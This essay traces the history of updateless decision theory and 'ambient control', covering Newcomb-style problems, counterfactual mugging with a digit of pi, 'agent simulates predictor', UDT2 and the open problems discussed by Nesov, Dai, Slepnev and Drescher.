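In Newcomb's problem, this function has F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. A rival function G could have G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 5. If the agent takes one box, G(A) = U is true, but the agent can't prove it, because a proof would also show that it won't take both boxes. The uniqueness of the utility function therefore depends on the same limit on self-prediction as the decision procedure does.

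This approach is more general than controlling the output of a program. U can be anything that axioms can define, including an infinite set or a structure that no program could compute. Nesov concluded that ambient control can in principle extend to anything, although some definitions give the same result whatever the agent does. His notion of preference also covers both Dai's world programs and Dai's utility function.

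The uniqueness proof doesn't show that the agent will find a utility function, or even that one exists. It also assumes that the agent still has time to derive the contradiction. Nesov had not formalised this condition, and he listed it as his first open problem. Sawin raised the more practical difficulty that in a complicated world the agent may not find the proofs it needs in a reasonable time, so it would need some way to reason with uncertain ones. Dai's algorithm at least allows for such uncertainty, because his subroutine returns probabilities. In 2016, Andrew Critch's *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* still listed "Defining logical control" as its first problem.

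### "Choose" or "control"?

In August 2009, Drescher objected to the word "control" in Yudkowsky's phrase "logical control". He preferred to say that we "choose" the output of a mathematical function, or have a choice about it, because "control" suggests causing it. Yudkowsky thought "choose" suggested several real possibilities and "control" fitted better with determinism. Drescher replied that the alternatives were only the "if" parts of counterfactual statements, which determinism allows. He said the disagreement was purely about terminology.

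Nesov kept the term "control" and applied it more widely. In another discussion, a commenter was willing to say that you control a light wired to respond to whether the number of your open eyes is odd or even, but not that you control the abstract fact that the light responds to. Nesov replied that control's role in decision theory is to present the consequences of possible decisions for the agent to evaluate. If an agent can care about abstractions, it needs a notion of control that includes them.

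The choice of word doesn't affect the proofs, but Drescher's is less likely to suggest that the agent changes the output of world2(), which is the same before and after the decision.

### Whose idea was it?

Nesov credited Yudkowsky with the idea that a decision can control the world through more points than the agent's actual location. He credited Dai with the first scheme in which an agent infers these dependencies for itself, and Slepnev with showing that an agent can find the necessary proofs. Slepnev's first algorithm found such proofs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Slepnev claimed credit only for his specific formalization and said it built on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which in turn built on the work of Dai and Yudkowsky.

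Nesov at first underestimated how much of the idea was already in UDT. In Dai's simple examples, the world program calls the agent explicitly, and Nesov took this to be how the whole theory worked. He later admitted the mistake, writing that UDT was "secretly ambient control", expressed slightly less formally. Dai's routine S′ had already played the part that agent2() plays in world2(). Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine also included the search for the points from which an agent controls the world. Nesov said that the commenter AlephNeil had understood this when he had not. AlephNeil had also written an introduction to the theory, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), and credited the theory to both Dai and Nesov in the comments.

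## What did the decision theory mailing list work on, and what stayed unsolved?

Nesov continued this work with several others, including Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, on a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. The earliest public traces of the list are two messages from 11 and 12 April 2010, which Dai later copied into *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*. LessWrong users also called it the SIAI list, after the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded. In early 2010 Dai mentioned that the institute had invited him to a small decision theory workshop, and the list may have grown out of that.

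One of Nesov's threads on the mailing list was called "Ambient decision theory go-through". His short wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the theory as a variant of UDT that replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematical proofs. Nesov told a LessWrong reader that the theory in its current form had known philosophical and mathematical bugs and probably wasn't worth the bother. He also hadn't yet written up the version that covers mathematical structures more general than programs, though his October 2010 post on preference does cover them.

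The archive is closed, so outsiders can't establish when the list began, who else belonged to it, which bugs Nesov meant, or whether he fixed them. Slepnev's public comments leave similar gaps. In one, he reminded Nesov that an "existential" patch by Dai had failed, but he didn't explain what the patch was.

Much of the work that became public concerns how an agent should treat facts it can calculate. Under UDT, an agent doesn't update on its observations, but it also learns by thinking, and Dai's algorithm doesn't stop it from updating on the results.

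### A player that can simulate its opponent

Dai had raised the problem in August 2009, in the comments on Yudkowsky's summary of TDT. Two similar agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and the second sees the first one's move before choosing. If the second player updates on that move, it no longer treats its own choice as evidence about what the first player did, so it defects. A UDT agent doesn't update on the move, so the two choices remain correlated.

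Dai then supposed that the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first. Calculating the first player's move removes the second player's uncertainty about it, so the correlation disappears again and the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so both do worse than if they had cooperated.

Nesov replied that the first player's move might depend on the second's, in which case a simulation wouldn't produce a definite answer. Dai answered that the second player could keep simulating until the first ran out of time and had to output something. Nesov objected that exact simulation is brute force, since one can often prove general facts about a program without running it. He also asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection.

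In Dai's formulation, the agent can't choose whether to simulate its opponent, because the mathematical intuition subroutine determines that and the agent doesn't optimise how the subroutine works. Dai thought the second player might do better with a subroutine that wasn't designed to be as accurate as possible. But he noted that simulating the opponent is sometimes clearly right, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a general ban on simulation wouldn't solve the problem.

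Another commenter asked how the first player could foresee any of this if it couldn't simulate the second, then suggested that it might not need to. The first player could reason that any opponent able to simulate it would do so, conclude that the two players' choices were uncorrelated, and defect.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

On 5 September 2009, Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaces the coin in his earlier problem with a mathematical fact. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, an even number, and asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on learning that it was even.

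The post grew out of an exchange with a commenter who saw no reason to ignore one's own calculations. The commenter proposed calculating the fact and paying only if it turned out to be the one Omega rewards, which seems to win either way. If it is, Omega's simulation of you makes the same calculation and pays, so you get the reward, and if it isn't, you keep your $100.

Nesov tested this strategy on the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The agent's program is, in effect, "if the digit is odd, give $100", so it pays when run normally. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, Omega replaces the part of the program that calculates whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", then runs the altered program. That program doesn't pay, so the agent misses the $10,000 even though the digit is odd.

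According to Nesov, we do the same thing when we ask what someone would have done if a coin had landed differently: we replace what they know about the coin and leave the rest of their thinking alone. He concluded that the two problems are essentially the same, and that it is a mistake to think a coin could have turned out differently but a logical truth couldn't. In the comments, he said that an AI acting on human preferences should pay. He thought humans probably should too, but he had changed his mind more than once, because humans may stop caring about the alternative once they learn the fact.

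One commenter pointed out that Omega could look up the digit first and reliably extract money. Nesov replied that, as with the coin, Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the result.

Another commenter asked whether you should still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the number 0. You would then have to work out what you would do if 0 were odd, and the commenter argued that this question has no objective answer because the result depends on how Omega alters your program. If you knew Omega's method, you could rewrite yourself to get the reward, so no decision procedure would be reflectively consistent across all such problems. The question of what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was odd does have an objective answer, because Omega can run your unaltered program on that message.

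Nesov accepted that changing whether 1 is even would be much harder than changing a digit of pi, because knowledge of small numbers affects so much of an agent's thinking. He still expected the method to generalise. But in his post he didn't explain how to find the right piece of code when the calculation isn't a separate part of the program, beyond writing that the meaning of the problem identifies it. A later LessWrong reader complained that Nesov had merely reduced logical uncertainty to ordinary uncertainty, without giving a standard way to construct the counterfactual. This is a fair description of one analogy in the post, in which the position of the digit is random, but the altered program is at least an attempt at a construction.

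Dai suggested that the agent might be uncertain about its own source code instead. When its calculation returns "odd", it can't tell whether the digit is odd or Omega has altered the program to return that answer. It should therefore act as if it didn't know, and pay. This version doesn't require that the digit could have been different. Nesov later replied that an agent can know its code perfectly and still be uncertain about what the code will do, and that this second uncertainty is the one that matters. He added that he still had serious gaps in his understanding.

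*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* applies the argument for paying to an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi. The AI writes a program to answer Omega on its behalf. The program has all the computing power it needs, and the AI receives the winnings. Telling the program to pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The stakes are the same as in the original mugging, so the AI accepts if it considers both outcomes equally likely.

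The program may then find the answer as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, but the AI still wants it to pay. Reflective consistency therefore seems to require a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent never revises. Nobody had a satisfactory account of such a prior. The problem came up again at a September 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly SIAI). *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports a series of proposals, mostly by the post's author and Paul Christiano, ending with one that seemed to work.

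### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010 Drescher turned the Prisoner's Dilemma example into a version of Newcomb's problem, which became known as "Agent simulates predictor", or ASP. He credited Dai and others with the earlier examples he had distilled into it. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011 with Drescher's permission.

The predictor in ASP has much less computing power than the agent. It can't simulate the agent, so it reasons about what kind of agent it faces. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out whether box B is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this and leaves B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that the predictor could recognise as a one-boxer would have received $1,000,000.

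*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a precise version. The predictor uses the axioms of set theory, but it can examine only proofs up to a certain length. It fills B if it proves that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic but can examine much longer proofs. It looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then one that pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action it finds. The predictor can reason as follows:

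1. Suppose B is full. The agent can prove this by tracing every step of the predictor's search. It then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
2. Suppose B is empty. The agent can prove this too, so it proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000. Arithmetic proves only truths, so the agent finds no proof that an action pays more, and it takes both.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.

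Set theory can prove that arithmetic proves only true statements, so the predictor can find this argument within its limit, and it leaves B empty.

The proof-searching agents of Nesov and Slepnev did well in the ordinary Newcomb problem because they learned the prediction only by supposing an action of their own. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem (ASP), the agent can learn the prediction separately, and then treats it as fixed. It proves that taking one box would pay $0 and never finds a proof that taking one box would pay $1,000,000. Slepnev explained in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) that the existing versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". To find the better proof, the agent would have to know that it would use only a small part of its computing power.

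Swapping the axioms and the limits reverses the result. If the agent uses set theory with limited proofs and the predictor searches arithmetic without a limit, the agent can quickly prove that the prediction will match its action, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Computing power is therefore not the whole explanation. A commenter noted that in the losing version, the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 and fails to prove that it pays $1,000,000.

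### Is the problem fair?

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought ASP was badly posed. One argued that a predictor should be allowed to respond only to an agent's strategy, meaning the decision it makes for each observation, not to the decision theory that produced it. Otherwise a problem could reward agents for choosing the first option in alphabetical order.

On the mailing list, Nesov had already written that one can't in general represent the environment as a function of the agent's strategy. Dai's reply of 12 April gave two examples that support this, because in both, how the agent reaches its decision matters at least as much as the decision itself. In the first, Omega simulates you for 10^100 steps and predicts that you will take one box only if the simulation does so within that time. You have 10^200 steps for the real decision, but to get rich you have to decide within the first 10^100.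 In the second, Omega puts $1 million in each of a million boxes except the one it predicts you will choose. It spends 10^100 steps on the prediction and you have only slightly more, so you need to be hard to predict.

Nesov nevertheless rejected ASP as an objection to UDT. When Slepnev included it in a list of five open problems in November 2010, Nesov replied that the predictor was in effect "a rock", because its output didn't depend on the agent's decision. He argued that the problem stipulated a rock that predicts two-boxing. An agent with a rock that predicts one-boxing would face a different problem, and comparing the two doesn't show what to do in either. Nesov considered the argument for ASP another example of explicit dependence bias.

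Drescher agreed that the predictor didn't depend on the agent's decision under UDT's definition of dependence. But he questioned whether that definition was right, and thought that UDT's own answer was not enough reason to accept it. Slepnev added that a human could win in this situation while a UDT agent couldn't.

In 2023 Dai returned to the thread to say that the predictor, unlike a rock, reasons that a UDT agent will inevitably simulate it, update on the result and take both boxes. Nesov's description leaves out that the prediction depends on how the agent treats its calculations, even if it doesn't depend on the agent's final action. Nesov's argument is stronger for an agent whose way of thinking is already settled. He allowed that choosing which AI to build is a genuine decision, and anyone making it has a reason to avoid building the agent that gets $1,000.

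Nesov replied to Dai that he now preferred a version of ASP in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and can use the result in any way. The agent and the predictor can then each behave so that the other never learns some fact about it. This version is closer to Dai's position than the rock was, because the agent's choice of whether to calculate is now part of the problem.

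A commenter in another discussion doubted that a weak predictor could be reliable, because a much stronger agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. An agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong could do this, but Drescher's agent wants money and takes both boxes whatever the prediction, so it is easy to predict. The commenter also asked how the agent knows that the predictor will be right the first time they meet, which is harder to answer.

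### Choosing when to stop calculating

In 2010, one commenter suggested to Slepnev that the agent could refuse to simulate the predictor, or could take one box whatever the simulation showed, and compared the second option to paying in counterfactual mugging. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that gives this answer automatically.

Dai proposed UDT2 on the mailing list in January 2011. A UDT2 agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so, rather than choosing a mapping from inputs to outputs as in UDT1.1. At regular intervals, it interrupts its mathematical intuition and checks what would follow from becoming each possible program now. One option is to keep thinking and check again later.

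In Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could become a program K, which simulates the original players and cooperates only if both turned into K before a deadline. If the stronger player discovers that the weaker one has become K, it can prove that the weaker one will defect unless the stronger one becomes K too, so it has a reason to cooperate even after the simulation. Dai thought that UDT2 also solved ASP, but he left the precise formulation open and later wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

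The same difficulty affects bargaining. Slepnev's list includes a game in which two players each demand a share of $10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $10. A human facing a superintelligence can demand $9. The superintelligence predicts this and can do no better than demand $1. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein used a version of this game in 2015. Soares and Fallenstein also ask more generally how to construct a world in which a deterministic program does something it doesn't do. Policy selection alone doesn't answer this, since an agent still needs to know what would follow from each policy, including what a human opponent would demand.

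Dai wrote in 2023 that the lesson seems to be to be "logically updateless", but that it is an open question how to do this without creating other problems. Neither Demski's open-minded UDT nor his 2025 work with Hsia and Rapoport provides the missing account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were false.

Another 2023 LessWrong comment suggests replacing the single policy with many smaller agreements. Suppose one version of an agent knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, a second doesn't know, and a hypothetical third "knows" that it is even. The first has no reason to deal directly with the third, which it regards as impossible. But the first takes the second seriously, and the second can't rule out the third, so the first can give some weight to the third's interests as the second understands them. This resembles Nesov's 2009 suggestion that coordinating one agent's decisions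 is a case of cooperation between processes. The comment doesn't specify how the versions would bargain or how much weight each would get.

### What else stayed on the list

Nesov thought one of Slepnev's other problems was easy in principle. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and each pays $1 more if someone ever proves that standard arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that needs to prove an exact payoff for each action can't choose. Nesov proposed letting the agent compare sets of possible payoffs, $5 or $6 for A and $10 or $11 for B, which makes B the clear choice.

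A commenter replied with a harder case based on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Option A pays $5, plus $6 if someone proves that the answer is no. Option B pays $10, plus $5 if someone proves that the answer is yes. An agent confident that a proof of "no" will arrive should choose A, which is then worth $11, while B is worth only $10. But comparing the sets of possible payoffs, $5 or $11 for A and $10 or $15 for B, makes B look better. The agent therefore also needs probabilities for mathematical statements.

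Nesov agreed that games between agents that know each other's source code would remain unsolved without a better understanding of logical uncertainty. Dai wrote in 2023 that these games were still an open problem, along with ASP, the $10 game and a problem about mixed populations that Nesov had considered resolved.

In Dai's version of that last problem, one member of a group of TDT agents mutates into a causal agent. Everyone knows this has happened, but not to whom. When two members meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a TDT agent cooperates because its partner probably follows TDT too. The mutant defects and does better than the rest. It would not want to become a TDT agent or hand its decisions to an AI that follows TDT. Dai didn't think this necessarily showed that TDT or UDT was wrong, but he asked how we could know we are not in the mutant's position.
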